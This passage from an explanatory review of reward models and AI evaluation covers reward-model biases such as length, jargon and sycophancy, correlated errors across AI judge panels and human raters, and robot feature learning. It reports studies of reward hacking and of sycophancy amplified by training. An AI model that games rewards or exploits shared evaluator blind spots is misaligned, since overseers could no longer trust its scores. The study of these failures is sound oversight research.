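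Another team had trained Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on more than 630,000 preferences, the largest dataset, and a large gap remained. This result is the most striking but also the hardest to interpret, because that team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text and may preserve its biases too. Christian and colleagues say more targeted experiments would be needed to separate the two effects. They also note that one-word answers are a narrow test, that their own training runs used models with only two or three billion parameters, and that they followed only two kinds of value through training.

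No answer to "the greatest thing ever" is wrong, so the study measures inherited leanings rather than blind spots. The preference data may also have contained very few comparisons relevant to love and freedom. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Skywork-Reward* that more than a third of the pairs in the first version of their collection were mathematics problems. Where the comparisons don't settle a question, the reward model's scores have to come from what the base model already learned. The same would apply to a feature that rarely appears in the comparisons, such as an ambulance.

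### How much of the human preference gets through

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared a reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF, which contains 160,800 comparisons. The earlier version had learned only from other datasets, on tasks such as summarising. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each answer for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the comparisons were supposed to teach. The researchers called the other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, "spoiler features". They then fitted this regression:

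reward = baseline for the prompt + sum of (β × feature) + error

Each feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. A feature's *imprint* is its β, the number of points it adds to the reward when the other features stay the same. Training raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. So the comparisons mostly had the intended effect, although eloquence still added points by itself.

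*Alignment resistance* is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the answer that people rejected higher. It fell from 43 to 26 per cent, which is still high for comparisons the reward model had trained on. In 8 per cent of pairs, the reward model matched the human choice before this training but not after.

A reward model's resistance to human labels doesn't show whether the model or the people were wrong. In pairs where the reward model matched people's choices both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people 86 per cent of the time when it had a preference. In pairs where the reward model contradicted people's choices both times, that figure was only 34 per cent. Revel and colleagues suggest that the two models share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the evaluators'. Careless human labels would produce the same pattern,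 though. GPT-4 Turbo had no preference in 73 per cent of all pairs, so many of the human choices may have been close to arbitrary.

The researchers also had a language model reword a small sample of the answers without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with people fell from 74 to 71 per cent, and the only feature with a significant effect was how positive the text sounded.

### Five controlled edits

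In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used rewriting to test five cues common in chatbot answers: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each cue, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote every answer to add the cue, then rewrote the new version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so that both versions had the traces that rewriting leaves.

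Four reward models trained on Skywork data, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, scored both versions. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. The table gives averages for the four reward models.

| Cue | Reward models scored the version with the cue higher | People preferred the version with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
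| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

The reward models seem to have copied people's preference for structure accurately, since both favoured lists. For length and jargon, people usually preferred the version without the cue, but the reward models favoured the cue about twice as often as people did. Across all five cues, the amount of a cue had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. If the reward models had copied these people's preferences accurately, their correlation would also have been slightly negative.

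Similar overall rates can hide disagreement about individual answers. Reward models and people favoured sycophantic versions at similar rates, but they disagreed on 40.6 per cent of the pairs, close to the 39.4 per cent average for all five cues. Some of this disagreement comes from inconsistency among the human judges. The paper's agreement figures imply that the three judges were unanimous in only about 16 per cent of the length pairs that had a clear majority, compared with 57 per cent of the vagueness pairs. The vagueness result is more reliable in that respect, although the researchers judged those pairs themselves.

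### Copying, exaggerating and optimising

To see where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one answer contained a list, that answer was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4 per cent of the time. They conclude that reward models can turn slight patterns in the data into much stronger preferences.

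The training labels in the first version of Skywork have been described as human, but people labelled only 13,930 of its 81,973 pairs. GPT-4 or another reward model, built on Llama, labelled the rest. Some of the preference for jargon may therefore have been copied from another model. The data also contained cues unrelated to anyone's preferences. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that in about 30 per cent of the collection, a stray marker that opens a turn in a conversation appeared only in the rejected answers.

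Even a reward model that copied its labels perfectly could lead to a policy that exaggerates the preferences in them. If answers with jargon win 54.4 per cent of comparisons against otherwise equal answers, the Bradley–Terry formula makes jargon worth about 0.18 points. This small bonus puts the jargon version ahead in every pair where nothing else differs, so counting which version scores higher can make a slight preference look absolute.

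Training the policy then magnifies the bonus. The usual objective penalises moving away from the starting policy, with the penalty's weight set by β. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If half of the starting policy's answers contain jargon and nothing else affects the reward, that share rises to about 85 per cent when β is 0.1 and about 97 per cent when β is 0.05.

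Exaggeration can thus come from the reward model, the optimisation or both, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier evidence often couldn't separate the two. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises that paper's analysis as showing that training at first makes the policy more agreeable if the starting policy's agreeable answers earn more reward on average than its other answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained no policy in their controlled edits, so the differences they found between people and reward models arose before any optimisation.

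### Correcting cues that developers know about

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried a correction. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given cue, had GPT-4o add the cue to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models on the new pairs. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and their scores on RewardBench barely changed.

Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness (22.8 percentage points) and jargon (17.1). Disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy, though both changes were within the margin of error. The reward models had not overrated structure or sycophancy relative to people, so there was little reason to penalise these cues. The method requires developers to know the cue and which way the reward model errs.

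Newer reward models still have such problems. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Developers had trained several of the newer ones not to favour long answers, and these tended to favour short answers instead, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Prefacing correct answers with an expression of uncertainty reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent.

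Fein and colleagues also looked at questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no view. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. They could evidently identify the right answer, but gave the user's opinion too much weight. The base model also seemed to matter. Of two reward models with the same size and training pipeline, the one built on Llama favoured the wrong answer 31 per cent of the time, and the one built on Qwen 24 per cent.

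### Averaging several reward models

If each reward model made only its own errors, averaging several would largely cancel them. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran an early, thorough test of this idea at Google. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size.

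All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one of them picked the best of several candidate answers, models that shared its pretraining also scored its picks highly, while those with different pretraining scored them much lower. Ensembles of differently pretrained models therefore worked better than single models or ensembles that shared pretraining. In one summarisation test, the chosen summaries beat the starting policy's 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with five reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and 90 per cent with five fine-tuned from different ones.

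However, all members of the ensemble shared some errors. Lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the chatbot preference data. After training on the ensemble's scores, the policy used lists in about half of its answers. On another task, summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues think training moved the policy towards answers unlike any that people had compared, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way. The five pretrained models had also learned from the same text and the same preferences, so they were not very diverse.

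Later work suggests that greater variety isn't enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training in which four language models from different developers judged solutions to mathematics problems, and their average verdict served as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a guarantee that ensembles reduce such failures, but the guarantee holds only if the members are unbiased. The paper also warns that members built on the same base model may make the same errors.

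*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error all the judges make, so developers need some outside measure of quality. In one of the paper's tests, four judges were only as useful as about 1.5 independent ones. Averaging the scores of five judges instead of using one still made the selected answer to a mathematics problem correct 2.8 percentage points more often.

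### Telling the two sources apart

When a policy ignores something important, developers need to know whether the evaluators missed it or the reward model failed to learn it from their judgments, because hiring more perceptive evaluators won't help in the second case. The most direct check is to have evaluators and the reward model compare the same pairs of examples, with each pair differing only in the feature being tested. For the self-driving car, developers could pair footage of it driving past an ambulance with a copy in which the ambulance is digitally replaced by a van.

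| People's ratings change | Reward model's score changes | Where the gap is |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, in the same direction | In neither, so the fault is probably in the policy or its training |
| Yes | No | In the reward model |
| No | Yes | In the evaluators |
| No | No | In the evaluators, and possibly in the reward model too |

In the last case, developers could retrain the reward model on labels from people who know about the ambulance. If the score still doesn't change, the reward model has a gap of its own. They could then use the same labels to train another reward model from a different base model, as Christian and colleagues did. If the gap disappears, it probably came from the first base model.

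Different people should rate each version, since anyone who saw the two side by side would notice the ambulance. Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that isolating a cue made it more noticeable to their judges than it would be in ordinary training data. The raters should also resemble the people who gave the original labels, because otherwise the test will measure the blind spots of a different group.

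*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes an automated version of this comparison. The method counts a cue as a possible bias only if the reward model disagreed with people about a pair and edits in both directions confirm that the cue affects the score. The first condition avoids flagging preferences that people share, but it also excludes any cue that people and the reward model misjudge in the same way.

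## Overlapping errors and what agreement between evaluators shows

If people and a model misjudge something in the same way, a test that looks for disagreement between them will not find the error. How serious this is depends on how often their mistakes coincide. The evidence on that is mixed, and the frequency seems to vary by task.

### Mistakes that people and models share

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer or colder. It should get colder because it isn't on the stove, but people and models both tended to choose "warmer". Because each question had only two options, everyone who got it wrong gave the same wrong answer.

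People were right 71 per cent of the time, but details that shouldn't matter greatly affected their accuracy. When the scenario had coffee on the table instead of soup, 79 per cent of people answered correctly, but when it had stew, fewer than 1 per cent did. Models were sensitive to similar details. For Gemma-4-12B, the model that most resembled people, the strength of its preference for the right answer correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy across question types.

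In a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong when they saw it again, and some defended their answers, so these errors were not just careless slips. Collecting more votes from people like these would not correct the label for the stew.

The strongest models in the study shared fewer errors with people. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 87 per cent, because they avoided many mistakes that people made. Both models are now fairly old, so current ones may share even fewer.

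Human and AI errors also overlap somewhat in medicine. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites research by Jiang and colleagues on screening mammograms, which found that lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. A likely reason is that some lesions leave little trace in the image.

### Mistakes that differ

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different pattern in a benchmark of questions meant to be easy for people, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions (76 per cent) and most accurate on questions about images (84 per cent). The 18 models averaged 98 per cent on the mathematical and rule-following questions and 83 per cent on those about images.

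Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between people's accuracy and the models' was −0.64, so categories that people found harder tended to be easier for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models had more trouble with counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

These figures are only loosely comparable, because people answered 315 candidate questions, while the models' scores come from the 136 that remained after filtering. The researchers chose candidates that caused at least one model to fail, then removed those that fewer than three out of four people could solve. This filtering removed many of the questions that both people and models might have failed. Even so, people and models both sometimes accepted a false premise. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four people named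 a real treaty.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) examined wrong answers in finer detail. They used puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model tried to edit a program for the correct rule so that it produced that exact answer. This worked for about half of people's errors and about half of models' errors.

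The resulting programs had similar faults for people and models. Both oversimplified, settled for rules that fitted only some of the examples, and saw connections between unrelated features. One person's answer matched a rule that selected the rightmost object instead of the least common one, which works for the first two examples but not the third. On one set of puzzles, the programs for people's wrong answers were 19 per cent shorter than the correct programs, compared with 5 per cent for programs that the same procedure produced for right answers.

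But people and models can make the same kind of mistake on different cases. Amoei and colleagues give the example of anchoring, or fixing on a first impression, which a doctor may do with one patient and a language model with another, and then each can still correct the other. They cite a comparison by Zöller and colleagues on 2,133 medical case descriptions, in which models' errors were more like one another than like doctors' errors.

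This independence is easily lost once the model and the doctor interact. Amoei and colleagues also describe an analysis of 58 cases from a trial in which the two took turns answering. The model gave every diagnosis on the doctor's list in 48 per cent of cases when it answered second, compared with 3 per cent when it answered first.

People are therefore a partly independent check on models, and probably a better check on whether a model has counted the mugs correctly than on whether it has understood what happens to the stew.

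### Hard cases and shared blind spots

Evaluators can make the same mistakes even if they never meet. Amoei and colleagues recall a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson on 27 separately developed versions of a computer program. In a million tests of each version, the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

One explanation is that some cases are harder for everyone. Suppose a fifth of road scenes are foggy, and each of two evaluators misses 5 per cent of driving errors in clear weather and 30 per cent in fog. Each misses 10 per cent overall, so they would both miss the same error 1 per cent of the time if their mistakes were independent. But because they both do worse in fog, they actually both miss it 2 per cent of the time:

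0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.02.

Adding evaluators still helps in this example. If each has a separate chance of seeing through the fog, only about one error in 2,000 would get past all five. If they share a blind spot, five evaluators are as likely to miss the ambulance as one.

### False agreement

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define *false agreement* as two evaluators accepting the same false claim. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

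false agreement = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is how often their errors would coincide by chance. The second is the covariance of their errors, which is the additional overlap from their tendency to err on the same claims. It equals r times the product of the two standard deviations, where an evaluator that errs with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

Suppose one evaluator accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the other accepts 5 per cent. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 false claims.

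| Correlation between errors | False claims both accept | Share of the better evaluator's errors exposed by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 (0.5%) | 90% |
| 0.3 | About 25 (2.5%) | About 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 50 (5%) | 0% |

False agreement can't exceed 5 per cent because the better evaluator accepts only 50 of the claims. The correlation can't reach 1 because the other evaluator makes at least 50 errors that the better one avoids. Each evaluator's accuracy is the same in all three rows, so accuracy figures alone don't show how useful the second opinion is.

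When errors are rare, even a weak correlation between them greatly increases how often they coincide. In an example from Amoei and colleagues, a doctor is wrong in 9.5 per cent of 1,000 cases, a model in 7.5 per cent, and both in 1.5 per cent. The correlation is only about 0.1, but the errors coincide 2.1 times as often as the 0.71 per cent expected by chance.

Amoei and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure this overlap before adopting a model, with the doctor recording a diagnosis before seeing the model's. Their calculations also show that independence is hard to establish. If a hospital wanted to be confident that shared errors occur at no more than 1.2 times the chance rate, a doctor and model whose errors really were independent would pass only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60 per cent of audits with 20,000.

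### Finding shared errors without labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without labels, using pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both have accepted the same false claim.

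Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true statement, so the check proves that false agreement is at least 6 per cent. The actual figure is 10 per cent. The check misses the other 4 pairs because both models reject the true statement, which looks the same as two models agreeing on the truth.

A shared blind spot will usually produce consistent errors, which a check for contradictions can't detect. For example, evaluators who never notice ambulances will always accept "there is no ambulance in this scene" and reject "there is an ambulance in this scene", even when there is one. Training models to avoid contradictions would also make the check less sensitive without necessarily making the models more accurate.

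The researchers applied the check to 15 open-weight models from five families, using claims about arithmetic, general knowledge, film reviews and other subjects. They judged each claim in two ways, by the model's yes-or-no answer and by a probe trained to predict whether a claim is true from the model's internal activity. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted in their answers were false, but the check could prove an error rate of only 2 to 11 per cent.

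When both methods accepted the same share of claims, false agreement occurred on 9.1 per cent of false claims with the probes and 13.3 per cent with the models' answers. The probes' rate was lower because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28 compared with 0.25, so looking inside the models didn't make the errors more independent.

### Pairing models from different families

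Developers often try to avoid shared errors by choosing an evaluator from a different model family, for example by using a Llama model to check a Qwen model. Gorbett and colleagues found that this helped very little. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 9.8 per cent. With another type, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, while false agreement was slightly higher across families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4 per cent.

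This is because the correlation affects only the second term of the formula, which made up about half of false agreement. When the researchers used the first type of probe and compared only families with more than one model, pairing across families lowered this term from 4.9 to 3.8 per cent of false claims, while the chance term, p₁p₂, rose from 4.9 to 5.1 per cent.

False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 per cent. Measuring a pair's errors on the task in question therefore makes more sense than relying on the companies' names. A more accurate evaluator also reduces the chance term, but higher average accuracy does not help with a blind spot that remains.

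### Better models with more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how this overlap changes as models improve. They had to allow for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong in 82 per cent of cases. A standard correction is

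similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

These models would have a similarity of 0 if they agreed in 82 per cent of cases and 0.5 if they agreed in 91 per cent. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for whether the models gave the same wrong answer and how much probability they assigned to each option.

Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend.

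In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if models chose wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models that shared a developer or an architecture overlapped more, but accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither.

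Some of this agreement could come from tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, models that all answer correctly will appear to share an error, and better models will do so more often. Mistakes in the key are unlikely to explain all of the agreement, since Gorbett and colleagues also found correlated errors on simple statements whose truth is hardly in doubt.

Overlapping errors distort the scores that models give one another. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake, and it can't give credit for the right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama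 model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

These studies seem to conflict with Studdiford and Lupyan's finding that stronger models resemble people less, but both could be right. As models improve, they may lose the mistakes they share with people and keep the ones they share with one another. Human evaluators could then catch mistakes that another AI evaluator would miss, at least on tasks where people can still judge the answer. This is only a possibility, however, because the studies used different tasks and models.

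### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how overlapping errors affect a whole panel. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 per cent. If the judges had made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent errors. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02 per cent.

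The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The *effective number of judges* converts this into the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the actual number of judges. For this panel, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2.

Varying the instructions made little difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.9. Keeping only the best judge from each family did not help either. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most alike, at 0.60. The more reliable methods of combining votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they used the right answers to weight each judge's vote.

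### What averaging leaves behind

The formula for the effective number comes from splitting each evaluator's error into a part shared with the others and a part of their own. If each evaluator's error has variance σ², the variance of the average error is

σ² × (r + (1 − r) / k).

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but r stays where it is. The table shows how quickly extra evaluators stop helping.

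| Correlation between errors | 3 evaluators count as | 12 evaluators count as | Unlimited evaluators count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12 | Unlimited |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The last row includes an example from Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, of twelve evaluators with similar training whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their verdicts reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. If they also make random slips, averaging reduces the typical size of those errors to 0.29 times that of a single evaluator. The panel's verdicts therefore become much more repeatable but remain almost as biased as one person's.

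The effective number of independent evaluators can also hide a rare blind spot, because it describes errors across all cases. Suppose nine evaluators judge 1,000 scenes, of which 5 contain an ambulance. None of them notices the ambulances, and in the other scenes each makes mistakes independently 10 per cent of the time. The correlation between any two evaluators' errors is only 0.04, so the panel counts as 6.7 independent evaluators. For the five scenes with an ambulance, the panel is no better than one evaluator. Afrin and Shihab also note that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often every model fails at once.

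### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores can't reveal an error that all the judges make. A judge's score for an answer is the answer's quality plus the judge's error. If the quality were higher by any amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change.

Suppose three judges give a fluent legal answer 7, 8 and 9 out of 10. If the answer deserves 8, the judges' errors are −1, 0 and +1. If it deserves 4, because it relies on a law that no longer applies, the errors are +3, +4 and +5. The scores are the same in both cases, so nothing calculated from them can show which is true.

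Disagreement between judges measures only the errors they don't share. Averaging reduces those errors, so a panel whose members often disagree can still have a reliable average. Averaging doesn't reduce the errors they do share, which can make a panel badly wrong even when its members nearly always agree. Gorbett and colleagues prove a similar result for yes-or-no answers. If two models both accept one statement in a pair and reject the other, their answers would look the same whichever statement was true.

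Repeated approval can therefore make developers far too confident. Suppose a label is as likely to be right as wrong. Inspectors always approve right labels, and they approve wrong ones 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, each approval multiplies the odds that the label is right by five, so five approvals raise them to 3,125 to 1. Now suppose the inspectors share a bias that makes them all approve the same one in ten wrong labels. Five approvals then give odds of only about 10 to 1, and further approvals barely raise them.

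Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a method that treats judgements as independent can give arbitrarily high confidence to a wrong label when evaluators share a lasting bias. They also identify conditions in which repeat inspections, however many, cannot distinguish a correct label from a wrong one that the bias favours. Their own method allows for both possibilities and can request a new label instead of another inspection. It needs estimates, from a source other than the approvals, of how common the bias is and how it affects judgements.

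### When the reference shares the error

Developers often check AI evaluators against human labels. This works only if the labelers don't make the same errors as the evaluators.

In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 scenes that look alike to the car contain an ambulance. One AI evaluator approves of driving on in every scene, while another detects every ambulance and objects. The table shows how accurate each evaluator would appear if developers compared its judgments with labels from different people.

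| Reference labels from people who | Evaluator that never notices ambulances | Evaluator that always notices them |
|---|---|---|
| Notice every ambulance | 95% | 100% |
| Notice one ambulance in five | 99% | 96% |
| Never notice an ambulance | 100% | 95% |

Developers who used the second or third set of labels would choose the worse evaluator. They would also underestimate how often evaluators agree on a wrong answer. Two AI evaluators that never notice ambulances wrongly approve the same 50 scenes, but developers would find only 10 of these errors with the second set of labels and none with the third.

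Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, describes the same problem for numerical scores. Suppose judges' scores reflect both an answer's real quality and a shared liking for fluent prose, and that these two influences are unrelated and vary by the same amount. Quality then accounts for half of the variation the judges' scores share. A reference with no bias towards fluency would show this correctly. With a reference half as biased as the judges, three quarters of the shared variation would appear to come from quality, and with an equally biased reference, all of it would.

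Random mistakes in the human reference labels have the opposite effect. When a person mislabels a case by accident, every judge that got it right appears to have made the same error. Afrin and Shihab show that such noise looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. Human labels can therefore make shared error look smaller than it is if people have the same bias as the judges, or larger if people label carelessly.

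A second reference can separate this noise from the judges' shared error, provided the two references make unrelated mistakes. But two references that measure the same thing may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two language models from different families that they had kept as references. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they tended to rank answers to the open-ended prompts in opposite orders.

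Sunkavalli proposes a way to estimate how much of the judges' error each reference shares, using at least two judges and two references. The estimator worked in simulations, but it assumes that the judges have only quality and a single shared error in common. This assumption failed when Sunkavalli tested it on a panel of human raters and on a panel of language models from six providers, so nobody has yet validly applied the estimator to a real panel. Even if the assumption held, an error that affected every judge and reference equally would still count as quality.

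The same problem affects Kohli's comparison between people and models. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the panels of models. But Kohli counted the majority choice of those same annotators as the right answer. The estimate for people therefore reflects how individuals differ from the majority, and it would be the same however often the majority was wrong.

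## Feedback that supplies the missing feature

Adding evaluators doesn't supply a missing feature if none of them can detect it, so the remedy depends on who can. If the evaluator already notices the feature, developers need to get that knowledge into the policy. An evaluator who misses it may still notice it with help. If neither the evaluator nor the policy has any information about it, developers need a test, an instrument or another person to detect it.

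### Corrections that no known feature explains

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee, and its owner pushes the arm away from her body because she doesn't want coffee on her clothes. The robot's list of things she might care about includes the distance to the table and the laptop, but not to her. Most learning methods would still use her push to adjust the weights of the features on the list, so the robot would learn something she didn't mean.

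Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, proposed estimating how well any known preference explains such a push. Their model makes the probability of each movement proportional to

e^(−β × cost).

The cost depends on the preference the robot attributes to the person, such as "stay near the table". β measures how closely the person's movements follow that preference, and a β of 0 means the movements are random. Earlier methods usually fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it, and treat a low β for every known preference as a sign that a feature is missing.

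Suppose the owner can guide the cup along three routes: near the table, away from the laptop or around her body. Under "stay near the table", the first route costs 0 and the others cost 1. Under "avoid the laptop", the second costs 0 and the others cost 1. If she takes the route around her body, the probability of that choice under either preference is 4.5 per cent when β is 3 and 33 per cent when β is 0. With either preference, the robot therefore explains her movement best by treating it as random.

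The researchers tested this with 12 people who guided a real robot arm from a shelf to a table. When the task was to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the right preference. When the task was to keep the cup away from their bodies, β stayed low for every preference on the list.

The method requires little extra effort because it uses feedback that people give anyway, but it assumes that none of the features the robot already knows happens to fit that feedback. When people started from a different position, some of the routes that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently attributed those routes to the laptop. The method can also raise a false alarm when a single demonstration looks poorly explained. For example, people trying to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, whereas the robot's formula favoured dropping it straight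 away.

The more preferences a robot can represent, the more likely one of them is to fit the owner's movements by coincidence. Suppose the list in the three-route example also includes "avoid the lamp", and the route around the owner's body costs only 0.1 under that preference while the others cost 1. With β at 3, the route's probability is now 88 per cent. The robot has an explanation that fits well but is wrong, and the small remaining mismatch looks like ordinary noise in the owner's movements. Bobu and colleagues say that only much more input would reveal the problem, because each movement might fit some preference but eventually no single preference would fit them all. A large neural network can represent far more preferences than this robot, so a few surprising labels will probably fit one of them.

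Once the robot detects a poor fit, it can ask the person what they meant or ignore the correction. Ignoring it prevents the robot from learning the wrong lesson but also discards the evidence that something is missing.

### Teaching a feature by hand

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, use a low β as the cue to ask for a different kind of feedback. Their method has five steps:

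1. The person corrects the robot. If β is below a set threshold, the robot asks for help instead of adjusting its existing weights.
2. The person gives several *feature traces*, which are movements from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to the laptop, they hold the arm directly above the laptop and move it away until the distance seems safe. They then repeat this in other directions and from other heights.
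3. The robot turns each trace into comparisons. Every earlier position should have more of the feature than every later one, so a trace with 39 positions, about the average, gives 741 comparisons. The method also treats all the starting points as equally strong and all the end points as equally weak, so that different traces share a scale.
4. A small neural network learns from these comparisons to calculate the feature from raw data, such as the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with the strength of the feature in place of the reward.
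5. The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, then returns to the original correction and uses it to adjust that weight.

A demonstration of the whole task has to show both which features matter and how to balance them, while a trace isolates one feature. A trace also covers bad positions, such as directly above the laptop, that a good demonstration would avoid. In tests on a real robot arm, rewards learned with an expert's traces were closer to the true rewards than those learned from demonstrations, whatever the amount of data.

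The researchers then asked 12 people with technical backgrounds to teach three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. The resulting features were much better than untrained networks and not significantly worse than the experts' (p = 0.096), although such a small study could easily miss a moderate difference.

The method needs only ten traces per feature, but it assumes that the person knows what the robot is missing and can demonstrate it physically. The participants had been told which features to teach, so the study didn't test whether they could identify a missing feature themselves. Bobu and colleagues also doubt that people would know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. Traces can't help if the robot's sensors don't register the feature. For example, if the pillbox robot's camera can't resolve the letters on the tablets, moving its arm won't teach it to read them.

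### Asking about features that people taught poorly

A robot may also have a feature on its list but learn the wrong weight for it. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may carry it past the laptop at a different distance each time. The demonstrations don't show whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it.

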